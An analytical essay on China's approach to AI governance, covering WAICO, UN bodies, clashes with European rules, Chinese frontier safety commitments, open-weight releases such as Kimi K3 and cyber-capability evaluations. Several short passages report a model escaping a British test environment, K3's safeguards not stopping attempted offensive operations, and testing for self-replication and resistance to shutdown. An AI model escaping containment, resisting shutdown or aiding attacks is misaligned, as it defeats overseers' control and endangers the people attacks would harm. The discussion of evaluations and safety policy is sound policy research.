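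The next sentence of the 2023 initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' internal affairs. Many democracies could agree to this because they fear foreign influence operations. But the sentence also opposes using AI to intervene in other countries' "social systems and social order". Read broadly, this would cover a foreign chatbot that gives Chinese users an accurate account of the Tiananmen protests, whatever its developer intended.

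The UN resolution states none of this as bluntly, which helps explain why the General Assembly adopted it without a vote and the United States co-sponsored it. Its clause on the business environment is more about access to technology than censorship. China emphasized sovereignty more two months later, in a plan for carrying out the resolution. Wang quotes the plan as resting on "the principle of sovereign equality".

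Earlier in 2024, China had co-sponsored an American resolution that called for respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. China can evidently accept rights language when that language creates no legal duty and no outside body judges whether countries comply.

In 2025, China proposed mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. This requires the two countries to agree on what they are testing for. A French regulator would have little use for a pass on a Chinese content-safety test, but both countries could use a shared test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks.

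The initiative on agents deals with a newer problem, since agents from different countries may need to work together. CADE lists common methods for identifying agents, technical interfaces and communication rules among its proposals. A Chinese travel agent program could then book a room through a French hotel's program without either country adopting the other's rules on speech. This combination of common technical standards and separate political rules fits the section on diverse governance models, whose title Johanna Costigan quotes in DigiChina. The technical and political sides are not fully separate, because a common way to identify agents could also help a government trace the people who use them, depending on what the identifier reveals.

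### What WAICO can do

China has also founded an organisation to promote its approach, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists eight countries that joined soon afterwards: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November WAICO had 38 members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China was the first to ratify the agreement, and WAICO was still preparing to begin full operations.

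The 37 WAICO members that SESEC names include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, Britain, Japan or any EU country. India is also absent, which the Hungarian publication Ludovika attributes partly to Pakistan's membership. China is the only one of the 37 with companies near the frontier of AI development, so even a strict WAICO rule on frontier models would apply to few developers outside China.

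According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), WAICO's founding agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. SESEC reports that the agreement also commits WAICO to respecting national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". WAICO has three priorities: training people and widening access to AI, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's functions.

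The agreement creates only two organs: a Council of member states, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that two-thirds of all Council members must be present and that they first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. China would have no formal veto. If all 38 countries ratify and each has one vote, 26 make a quorum and 18 can pass a decision, fewer than half the membership.

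That arrangement makes more sense if the drafters expected votes on programmes, budgets and working groups than if they expected WAICO, which was founded on respect for sovereignty, to tell its members how to regulate AI. None of WAICO's announced functions involves setting binding safety limits, inspecting developers or penalising members. The Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could later set up a group on testing or incidents, but members would probably need a further agreement before inspectors could enter a company's offices.

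Technical standards are a more likely source of influence. A voluntary standard can become hard to avoid if governments require it when they buy AI systems or if Chinese suppliers build it into their products. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or lead in practice to the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

### China and the UN bodies

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose experts assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss it. Neither can make binding rules.

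China supported both UN bodies from the start. In 2023 it backed talks within the UN on "an international institution to govern AI", and in its 2025 action plan it called for help in setting up the two bodies and getting them running. At the launch of the Dialogue that September, Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, called the resolution behind them "a significant step forward". The same week, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

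China genuinely supports both bodies but has given up little so far, because neither can examine a Chinese model or overrule a Chinese law. China also calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, yet Caixin Global (2026) notes that WAICO operates outside the UN system. WAICO is supposed to support the UN, and the two can complement each other. But China has more influence in WAICO than in the UN, because it proposed and hosts WAICO and its main rivals are not members.

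### Where European rules conflict with China's

European governments have tried to limit what states may do with AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature in September 2024. ENSURED, a research project on global governance, stresses that the convention, unlike the voluntary texts before it, legally binds the countries that ratify it. The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, regulates AI according to risk and bans some uses.

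| Subject | European rule | Chinese rule or position | Could one text satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political speech | Convention: protect people's access to public debate and ability to form opinions freely | 2023 measures: no content that undermines national unity or social stability | No |
| Courts | Convention: stop AI from undermining judicial independence and the separation of powers | The party leads the courts and rejects the separation of powers | No |
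| Surveillance | AI Act: no use of biometric data to infer someone's political opinions or religion | No equivalent ban on the police or security services | No |
| Labels on AI content | AI Act: disclose deepfakes and mark AI output | Mandatory labelling standard | Yes |
| Most capable models | AI Act: test for severe risks and report serious incidents | Calls for global risk testing, but voluntary frameworks at home | Probably |

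The first conflict is the hardest to avoid. A Chinese chatbot that refuses to help organise a lawful petition does what its developer's regulators want, but it also restricts participation in public debate. Adding "in accordance with national law" to a joint text would let both governments sign, but it would remove the limit on the state that the European rule exists to impose.

Surveillance is less clear-cut because the European rules have exceptions. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, a news summary, notes that the convention allows exceptions for national security and does not cover national defence. Since China puts political security first, its government could try to use the national security exception for almost anything. But exempted activities must still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions, conditions China could not accept.

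Wang cites China's failure to sign the convention as an example of its reluctance to endorse commitments made outside its preferred frameworks. This is a poor example because the convention was at first open only to the Council of Europe's members, the EU and the countries that had helped negotiate it, and China was not among them. Her other example is better. China declined to endorse a plan for responsible military AI in Seoul in 2024 and opted out of a similar declaration in Spain in 2026, although the United States also opted out of the second.

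Countries can join both camps. Georgia signed the European convention in 2024 and joined WAICO in 2026, which it could do because WAICO does not require members to adopt Chinese content rules. Europe also exercises sovereignty in the sense of the 2023 initiative, since Chinese companies that sell AI in the EU must obey the AI Act. The two camps disagree over whether outsiders may also limit what a government does to its own people.

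### Censorship, markets and a seat at the table

Wang argues that wider adoption of China's approach would weaken the rights that AI affects most. She is right that the action plan protects privacy but leaves out free expression and access to information. The 2023 initiative leaves them out too. Both texts invite companies, researchers and civil organisations to take part, which qualifies her claim that China gives limited attention to anyone but states. However, neither describes how these groups could challenge a government's decision.

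Her most interesting case comes from Uganda, where developers adapted Alibaba's Qwen model into a chatbot for local languages. A China Media Project study found that the chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred narratives about China and also softened criticism of the Ugandan government. Chinese content rules may have influenced what Ugandans read about their own country, although China's stated principle is that Uganda should decide such things. The Ugandan government may well be happy with the result, and the clause gives Ugandan citizens no grounds to complain because China treats sovereignty as belonging to governments.

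It also does not help people whom China regards as having no state. Taiwan is building a language model on Taiwanese data so that it can depend less on Chinese models. Costigan doubts that Beijing would support the project, even though China often calls for respect for other cultures.

Commercial motives are easier to document than a plan to export censorship. WAICO's declared priorities include matching suppliers with customers. The NDRC's cooperation plan of July 2026 covers data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China calls WAICO a way of pushing developing countries onto Chinese AI technology, though she doubts that it will gain much influence without a broader range of members (DigiChina published both her comments and Costigan's). In CEIAS's *China's World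 AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, Veronika Blablová suggests that reading WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body might be the wrong starting point, and its priorities support her view.

Countries that become a market for China can still benefit. China has promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to an AI-generated summary from Caixin Global. Cambodia's prime minister asked for practical results such as access to advanced models and computing power.

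Many of these countries have also had little say in AI rules. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body found that 118 countries took part in none of seven prominent international AI initiatives. No African country helped negotiate the European convention. Zhang Xin, a Chinese law professor quoted in the Henan government's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026), expects China's approach to turn developing countries from "passive rule recipients" into "active co-developers". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua.

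Guterres also called for mutually recognised standards on testing, risk and liability, grounded in international law, according to Caixin Global. He was therefore not endorsing a right for states to be left alone. WAICO gives its members a say in discussions, but for now it sets no limits on frontier models. Democracies such as Brazil and South Africa more plausibly joined for access to technology and a larger role in making rules than to protect censorship.

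### Whether sovereignty rules out common safety limits

Chinese institutions reject the extreme version of the principle. Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026) says that global AI governance cannot succeed "if every country builds an entirely separate rulebook". The World Internet Conference, where Xi promoted cyber sovereignty in 2015, published Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which calls for a UN-centred safety framework. The report argues that AI risks cross borders and that individual countries "struggle to impose effective constraints" on them. Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the AI developer MiniMax contributed to it. Experts wrote the report, so it does not commit the government, but they evidently saw no conflict between sovereignty and common safety rules.

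In its July 2026 position paper, the Chinese government asserts digital sovereignty and also proposes global standards for testing the risk levels of large models. These positions are compatible if states keep control over domestic harms and cooperate on harms that cross borders. For example, a model that helps someone make a pathogen threatens every country, so governments cannot treat the risk as an internal affair.

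China has used its sovereignty to accept intrusive limits by treaty before. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and international inspectors visit Chinese chemical plants under it. The precedent is imperfect, because inspecting a chemical plant does not reveal how the party controls public opinion. Evaluators with full access to a Chinese model might learn about its political training as well as its dangerous capabilities.

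A common standard could avoid much of this problem if every country used the same tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and resistance to shutdown, and added its own content tests if it wanted them. An agreed rule that models must refuse to help make a nerve agent would also restrict content, but it would not threaten the party's control of political speech, so China would have little reason to object.

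Political manipulation falls between the two groups. China and European governments both oppose using AI to manipulate public opinion abroad, and some researchers count mass persuasion among the severe risks. But the governments could disagree about what counts as manipulation. Chinese officials could include accurate reporting on Tiananmen, while European officials could include a chatbot trained to hide what happened there. A common rule would either leave "manipulation" undefined or fail.

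Other parts of China's proposals could obstruct rules to limit severe risks more than the sovereignty clause does. The 2023 initiative gives all countries "equal rights to develop and use AI" and calls for making AI available under open-source terms. A ban on releasing the weights of dangerous models would partly conflict with that call. A cap on training that applied to every country would formally respect equal rights, though countries that are behind might see it as protecting the leaders. Letting only a few approved countries train frontier models would openly contradict equal rights. China might still accept this if it were one of the few, as it is under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would then have to explain the exception to the other members of WAICO.

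## Frontier safety commitments: what Chinese developers and the state have promised

A frontier safety commitment is a promise by a developer or a state to test the most capable AI models for severe risks and to limit those risks. It need not mention political speech, so a government that insists on its own content rules can still accept one. China's government signed an early statement on severe risks in 2023, and leading Chinese AI companies have since made several sets of promises. Few of these companies have made the hardest promise, to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

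### What a full commitment contains

In a full commitment, the developer names the severe risks it will look for, such as help with biological weapons. It sets a threshold for each one, a level of ability at which the model would be dangerous without extra protection. It says when it will test the model and which safeguards it will add if the model reaches a threshold, and it promises not to release the model if those safeguards fall short. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) calls such a document a frontier safety policy and credits the American developer Anthropic with publishing the first, in September 2023.

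Anthropic applied its policy in May 2025, when it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached one of the policy's thresholds. Before releasing the model, the company made its weights harder to steal and made it harder to trick into giving prohibited help. Because Anthropic had set the threshold in advance, it did not have to decide under commercial pressure how much risk to accept.

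The promise not to release a model is the hardest to keep, since a company that holds back a model can lose customers to a rival that releases one. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing this kind of collective action problem. Any assessment of Chinese companies' record should therefore consider that foreign companies do not always meet the international standard either.

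### China at the AI summits

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) says the declaration acknowledges that AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. The declaration set no thresholds and required no tests.

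At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China did not join the other governments' statement. The reason is unclear. Concern for stability does not obviously explain the decision, because China had accepted similar warnings about severe risks six months earlier.

Companies made separate and much more specific promises in Seoul. They agreed to assess risks before deployment, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, bringing the number of Chinese companies to three out of 20 signatories.

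The signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the 20 had not done so, including all three Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, found that the five leading American developers had all published frameworks, but it could not tell how far two of them were following theirs.

In Paris in February 2025, China signed a joint statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain declined to sign. A year later, in New Delhi, China and the United States both endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary initiatives. Both texts dealt more with access to AI and its benefits than with severe risks, so they required little of developers.

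CnAISDA, the Chinese association that made its debut at the Paris summit, used more specific language on severe risks than the official summit text. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the association's founding document advocates cooperation to stop terrorist organisations from misusing AI and supports early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. But the document does not commit the Chinese government to using such thresholds.

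### What Chinese companies have signed

In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a state-backed industry body, published safety commitments. Concordia AI and Zhang et al. both count 17 signatories, while the Carnegie Endowment counts 16. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, so these commitments cover far more of the Chinese industry than the Seoul commitments do.

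The companies promised to set up safety teams, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and carry out safety research, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. They also agreed to test their models before release and to keep testing them afterwards.

CnAISDA launched an expanded version, the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework, in Shanghai in July 2025. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, led the work. IT Home (2025), a Chinese technology news site, published the full text in Chinese and English. Signatories agree to name a person responsible for safety and to "red-team" a model (attack it to find its weaknesses) before each release or update. The new material covers international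 cooperation and misuse "in frontier fields".

The framework's English title uses both "security" and "safety" for *anquan*. In the Chinese version, the companies say that self-discipline is essential for gaining the trust of society, but the English version replaces "society" with "the international community". The framework was evidently meant for foreign readers as well as Chinese ones, though that does not make the promises insincere.

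AI Frontiers finds that the 2024 commitments closely mirror the Seoul ones, and both sets give attention to testing and transparency. But the 2025 framework, which builds on the 2024 commitments, has no thresholds for severe risks and no promise to withhold a model. Each company sets its own "risk baselines", which the framework does not define. For large models, the framework prioritizes testing general abilities and performance in areas such as healthcare, finance and law. It does not mention biological weapons, and Zhang and colleagues describe its clause on frontier fields only as a "possible nod" to catastrophic misuse.

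The same month, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a much more detailed document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, such as making it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents. A model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight. If a model crosses a red line, its developer may have to restrict further development or public release.

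| Element | Seoul company commitments (2024) | CnAISDA framework (2025) | Shanghai AI Laboratory framework (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | "Severe risks" in general | Misuse in "frontier fields" | Cyberattack, biological threats, loss of control |
| Thresholds | Each company sets its own | Undefined "risk baselines" | Yellow and red lines |
| Tests | Before release and, as appropriate, during training | Before each release or update | Before, during and after development |
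| Safeguards | Planned for models that reach a threshold | General measures for data, infrastructure and open-source releases | Stronger as a model approaches a line |
| Promise not to release | Yes, if safeguards fall short | No | Restrictions possible at a red line |
| Adoption | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | Chinese companies that signed | Offered as a model for other developers |

The Shanghai framework is the closest Chinese equivalent to a full commitment, but a research institute wrote it, and the companies with the most capable Chinese models have not collectively adopted it. The promises those companies did sign are harder to check. An outsider could confirm that a company has a safety team and a named person in charge, but could judge the quality of its red-teaming only if the company published the results.

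Only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results, according to a Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without disclosing what it found. State-affiliated institutes have been more open. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a comparison of Chinese and foreign models alongside its framework, and in November 2025 CAICT reported that two of 15 Chinese code-writing models it had tested were high-risk.

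DeepSeek did not sign the second round of company commitments, an absence AI Frontiers calls conspicuous. This is weak evidence that it had lost interest in safety, because it had signed the first version seven months earlier and the second repeated most of it. Five companies that had not signed in 2024 signed in 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. CAICT promised to work with signatories on disclosure, testing and verification, and that work will be better evidence of what the commitments mean in practice than the list of signatories.

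### Political content under law, severe risks under promises

Chinese law requires companies to meet political content rules before they launch a chatbot, but testing whether a model could help with biological weapons is at most a voluntary promise. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024, compares model filing to a licensing regime that tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. The CAC also punishes violations after launch, whereas the CnAISDA framework contains no penalties. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI applications, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products, according to a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree (2026).

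China regulates chatbots' political answers more strictly than their dangerous capabilities, which is odd for a government that fears disorder. The Carnegie Endowment points out that a chatbot answers one user at a time, so a forbidden answer about Tiananmen threatens the party less than a social media post that spreads to millions. But a single answer that helped someone attack a power grid could affect millions of people. If officials ranked risks only by the disorder one failure could cause, they would have regulated dangerous capabilities at least as strictly.

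Much of the difference arose because the CAC already had staff, legal powers and years of experience in content control when chatbots arrived, while Chinese models were not yet capable enough to make severe risks urgent. The United States also started with voluntary promises. California has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks only since January 2026, and there is no comparable federal law.

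Zhang and colleagues propose closing the gap through model filing. Before approving a service, regulators would require the developer to adopt a frontier safety policy and pass dangerous-capability evaluations, perhaps those the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already designed. Companies already know the filing procedure, and regulators would not need to build a new system. The proposal would not cover models that developers use only internally unless regulators also extended the filing rules to them.

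Their proposal in June 2026 indicates that China did not yet require such tests. The rules and guidance that followed have changed this only slightly. TC260's September framework covers severe risks in detail but is not binding. Merits & Tree reports that the NDRC said in July it would speed up work on an AI law, but that promise does not specify the law's contents.

The most important change so far came on 16 October 2026, when the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restrict AI tools that find software vulnerabilities. Until the catalogue is final, developers must register certain exports in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber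 Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

If the ministries adopt the draft, China will have binding limits on a severe AI capability, but only for what leaves the country. A developer could still release a model inside China without testing whether it helps hackers, even though a Chinese criminal could use it against a Chinese hospital. The draft would regulate severe risks partly by law instead of leaving them entirely to voluntary promises, but it would not create a general duty to test models before release.

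Chinese regulators can also act quickly without a new law. When companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of data security concerns. China's cyber emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Officials could respond to a dangerous frontier model in the same way, but only after someone noticed the danger.

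### Why open-weight models are the hard case

Such restrictions work poorly on open-weight models because developers cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. A commitment that covers these models therefore has to take effect before release.

China has strong reasons to keep releasing such models, which spread AI cheaply through the domestic economy and win users abroad. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted it as a local achievement. The next day, in a speech in Shanghai, Xi encouraged countries to support open source (text in People's Daily, 2026).

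American testers soon found reasons to worry about K3. It scored 32 percent on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24 percent for the Chinese developer Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which the US government's CAISI had considered the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. K3 was still well behind the best models. On 41 tasks involving the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, it never gained full control, while the strongest models in the comparison did so on an average of 20 tasks.

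Moonshot changed its approach for the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which launched in October 2026 with the weights due by 4 November. It removed cyberattack-related material from the training data and from the simulated tasks the model practised on, but kept general coding material. It said it did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot then measured the effect of the cuts on its own test, in which models find and exploit software flaws. The released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without the cuts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 scored 33.3 percent on the same test and DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 percent.

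The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, so it is still far better at hacking than K3. General coding skill probably accounts for much of this advantage, since a model that can find and repair a flaw has learned much of what it needs to exploit one. Removing far more of the hacking skill might have made the model worse at its main job.

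Moonshot's aim also differs from a threshold in a full commitment because it compares the new model with other models instead of measuring how much harm the model could do. If a rival releases a more dangerous model, Moonshot can release one almost as dangerous and still meet its aim. If every developer followed the same rule, the hacking ability of freely available models could still keep rising. A fixed threshold would not rise with rivals' releases, though Moonshot could reasonably reply that withholding its model does little good once a more capable one is available to everyone.

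Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, because organisations can use them to check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This benefit is real but hard to weigh against the risk of attacks. Anyone with the weights can train the model further on the kind of material that Moonshot removed, so removing it would hinder a well-equipped group less than an amateur.

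Even so, this is the clearest example of a Chinese developer limiting a severe capability before release and publishing the result. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026) calls Moonshot's account frank and unusual for a model launch. The company's motives are less clear. The draft export controls came out only a week earlier, probably too late to have affected training, although Moonshot may have known they were coming. It was also under pressure from Washington, and K3 had already attracted attention by escaping a British test environment.

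### Possible curbs on access to Chinese models

Chinese officials have considered going further by limiting overseas access to the country's best models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July, describes meetings between the commerce ministry, the NDRC and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two people familiar with the talks said participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. The limits might apply only to future models, and officials had not decided whether to introduce them.

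Legal experts had discussed a more precise scheme in May, according to a summary in a journal of China's Supreme People's Court. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, and more advanced ones a security review. Developers would be barred from releasing the most sensitive frontier models to the public, or allowed to offer them only within China.

Such a scheme would give China a rule against releasing certain models, which its companies' voluntary commitments lack. Its value for safety would depend on how officials chose the models. If they chose models that could help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, the scheme would closely resemble a legally binding frontier commitment. If they instead chose models with the greatest commercial or military value, some dangerous models could remain freely available while harmless but valuable ones stayed in China. Limiting a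 dangerous model to domestic users would also not protect China from misuse at home.

The motives described in the July report are mostly about rivalry. Officials wanted to keep valuable technology in the country and feared that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model to exploit weaknesses in Chinese software. The October draft similarly cites risks to critical infrastructure and government systems, and would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a state media report.

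The draft falls well short of a ban on open models. According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), it distinguishes between transferring a technology and giving customers access to a service, and leaves some digital services outside the controls on large models. A foreign company could therefore keep using a Chinese chatbot hosted on the developer's servers. Publishing weights looks more like a transfer, but it is unclear whether the ministries would treat it as one. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights went public in the same month as the draft.

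Cost could lead Chinese developers to restrict access to their models before any law requires it. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China notes in DigiChina that training frontier models is expensive and that developers need more revenue as models grow, which makes closed models more attractive. If Chinese companies stop publishing weights, foreign observers should be careful about treating the change as a safety decision.

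### Where stability aims favour commitments

The party's concern for stability gives it good reason to support promises to prevent AI from being used for fraud, cyberattacks or helping non-state groups with weapons. Fraud makes people angry at the authorities as well as the criminals. A cyberattack on a power grid or payment system could cause the sudden disorder that stability maintenance is supposed to prevent. Terrorists with a biological weapon would threaten any government. At the July 2025 conference in Shanghai, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

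This support has a limit, because the party wants to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals, terrorists and foreign rivals but may want them for the Chinese state. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, has said that China needs its own Mythos. China could therefore accept a rule restricting models skilled at hacking to approved users but oppose a ban on building them. Similarly, Washington has let selected American organisations use Mythos while keeping it from foreigners.

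Public disclosure fits less well with the party's aims. Under a full commitment, a developer publishes its thresholds and explains how it tests its models, and many researchers want developers to publish the results too. A report that a popular Chinese model can help people make weapons could alarm the public, embarrass the officials who approved it and damage sales abroad. The companies in the CnAISDA framework do promise to disclose their models' limitations and possible risks, but they decide how much to disclose.

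The state's growing interest in AI as a strategic asset makes openness harder still. The Carnegie Endowment reports that some DeepSeek employees have had to surrender their passports because they can access information that could count as state secrets. It adds that companies were once largely free to set their own frontier safety policies, but may now hesitate to depart from what they think the party wants. They could therefore adopt strong commitments if leaders clearly favoured doing so, and keep quiet otherwise.

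A promise to test models is more credible if employees can safely reveal that their company has broken it. California's law protects employees who report serious dangers, but none of the seven CnAISDA commitments does. In the July talks, Chinese officials discussed making any leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. An engineer who showed a journalist evidence of a skipped safety test might then risk prosecution, depending on how the authorities defined a leak.

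Independent critics also have less freedom in China than in democracies, though they have some. Concordia AI, a social enterprise, surveys Chinese developers, publishes unflattering findings about them, and co-wrote a major safety framework with a state-backed laboratory. It works with the authorities and promotes a goal they share. An organisation that publicly campaigned against a Chinese company or accused regulators of negligence would probably find it much harder to operate, because the party sees organised public pressure as a threat in itself.

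Confidential reporting to the government avoids most of these problems. Chinese law already requires companies to report illegal content to the authorities, and officials who fear disorder would want to hear about a dangerous model before the public does. China is therefore more likely to accept a commitment that requires developers to report test results to regulators than one that requires them to publish the results. Foreign governments would then need another way to find out what a Chinese model had been tested for and whether it had passed.

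## Evaluation standards: what each side tests for

Governments can act on each other's test results only if they know what the tests measured. Suppose China and Britain agree that developers should hold back any model that gives serious help with cyberattacks. A laboratory in Shanghai might ask a model written questions about hacking, while one in London might tell it to break into a simulated company network. The model could pass the first test and fail the second, and the two governments would then disagree about whether its developer had kept the agreement.

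Scores can differ even when the test has the same name. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave the Chinese model 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Two weeks later, a joint British and American report, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), gave the same model 24 percent. The difference is small, but under an agreement with a limit of 23 percent, the model would have been acceptable by the first score and too dangerous by the second.

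### The parts of an evaluation

Anyone who designs an evaluation has to make six decisions, and China's concern for stability affects some much more than others.

| Decision | How two testers might differ | Effect of stability aims |
|---|---|---|
| Risk definition | Which harms count | Strong, because political content counts as a harm |
| Tasks | Written questions or a simulated attack | Strong for content, weak for cyber and biology |
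| Access to the model | Downloaded weights or the company's online service | Some, because full access can reveal political training |
| Scoring | Whether the model refuses, or whether its help works | Strong for political answers only |
| Pass mark | A fixed limit or a comparison with other models | Weak for severe risks |
| Publication | Full report, summary or confidential filing | Strong, because bad results could alarm the public |

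In May 2026, TC260 published ethics guidelines for both companies and testing institutions. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* reports that the guidelines rank national interest and social order first, followed by individual well-being. They create no new rules, but a tester who followed them would have reason to treat an answer that helps start a protest as worse than one that misleads a single user.

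The choice of tests can change a result without any political motive. DeepSeek's own tests suggested that its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind, using tests that DeepSeek had not reported. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. But some of the tests are secret, which keeps developers from training on the questions and outsiders from checking them. Two governments that distrust each other would find secret questions especially hard to accept.

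Scoring can matter just as much. CAISI's biology test records whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. According to Zhang and colleagues, the framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025 recommends WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. These are public tests of biological knowledge and laboratory reasoning. A model that knows a lot of biology but refuses dangerous questions would correctly be rated a concern on the Chinese measure and safe on the American one.

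In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran American models with their companies' filters switched on, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters in Z.ai's online service. The comparison is fair for someone who downloads the model, but it may understate the protection that Z.ai gives its online customers.

CAISI measured the American models' capabilities using versions with those filters switched off, which normally requires the developer's help. Chinese evaluators have no such arrangement, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. Chinese testers therefore cannot examine the best American models on equal terms, whereas American testers can examine Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission. This imbalance gives China a reason to ask for something in return before it shares results on its closed models.

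### Who tests models in China

CnAISDA's members, which include Tsinghua University, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do the testing themselves, each with its own methods.

CAICT has the closest links to the government. The 15 code-writing models it tested in 2025 came from Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. According to Zhang and colleagues, one of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model. American officials want to measure much the same thing. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much more people can do with AI than without it. A shared method for measuring uplift would not require the two countries to agree about politics.

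The Shanghai AI Laboratory published the broadest Chinese comparison in July 2025, testing Chinese and foreign models against the yellow and red lines in its framework. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also in it for biology and chemistry. The cyberattack result is now out of date because Chinese models released in 2026 can build working attacks.

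Concordia AI tests models and, since November 2025, has run a public platform that compares Chinese and foreign models on severe risks. Its findings can embarrass a developer, but it has no power to stop a release. DeepSeek tests its own models, but those tests are unpublished, so outsiders can't use them.

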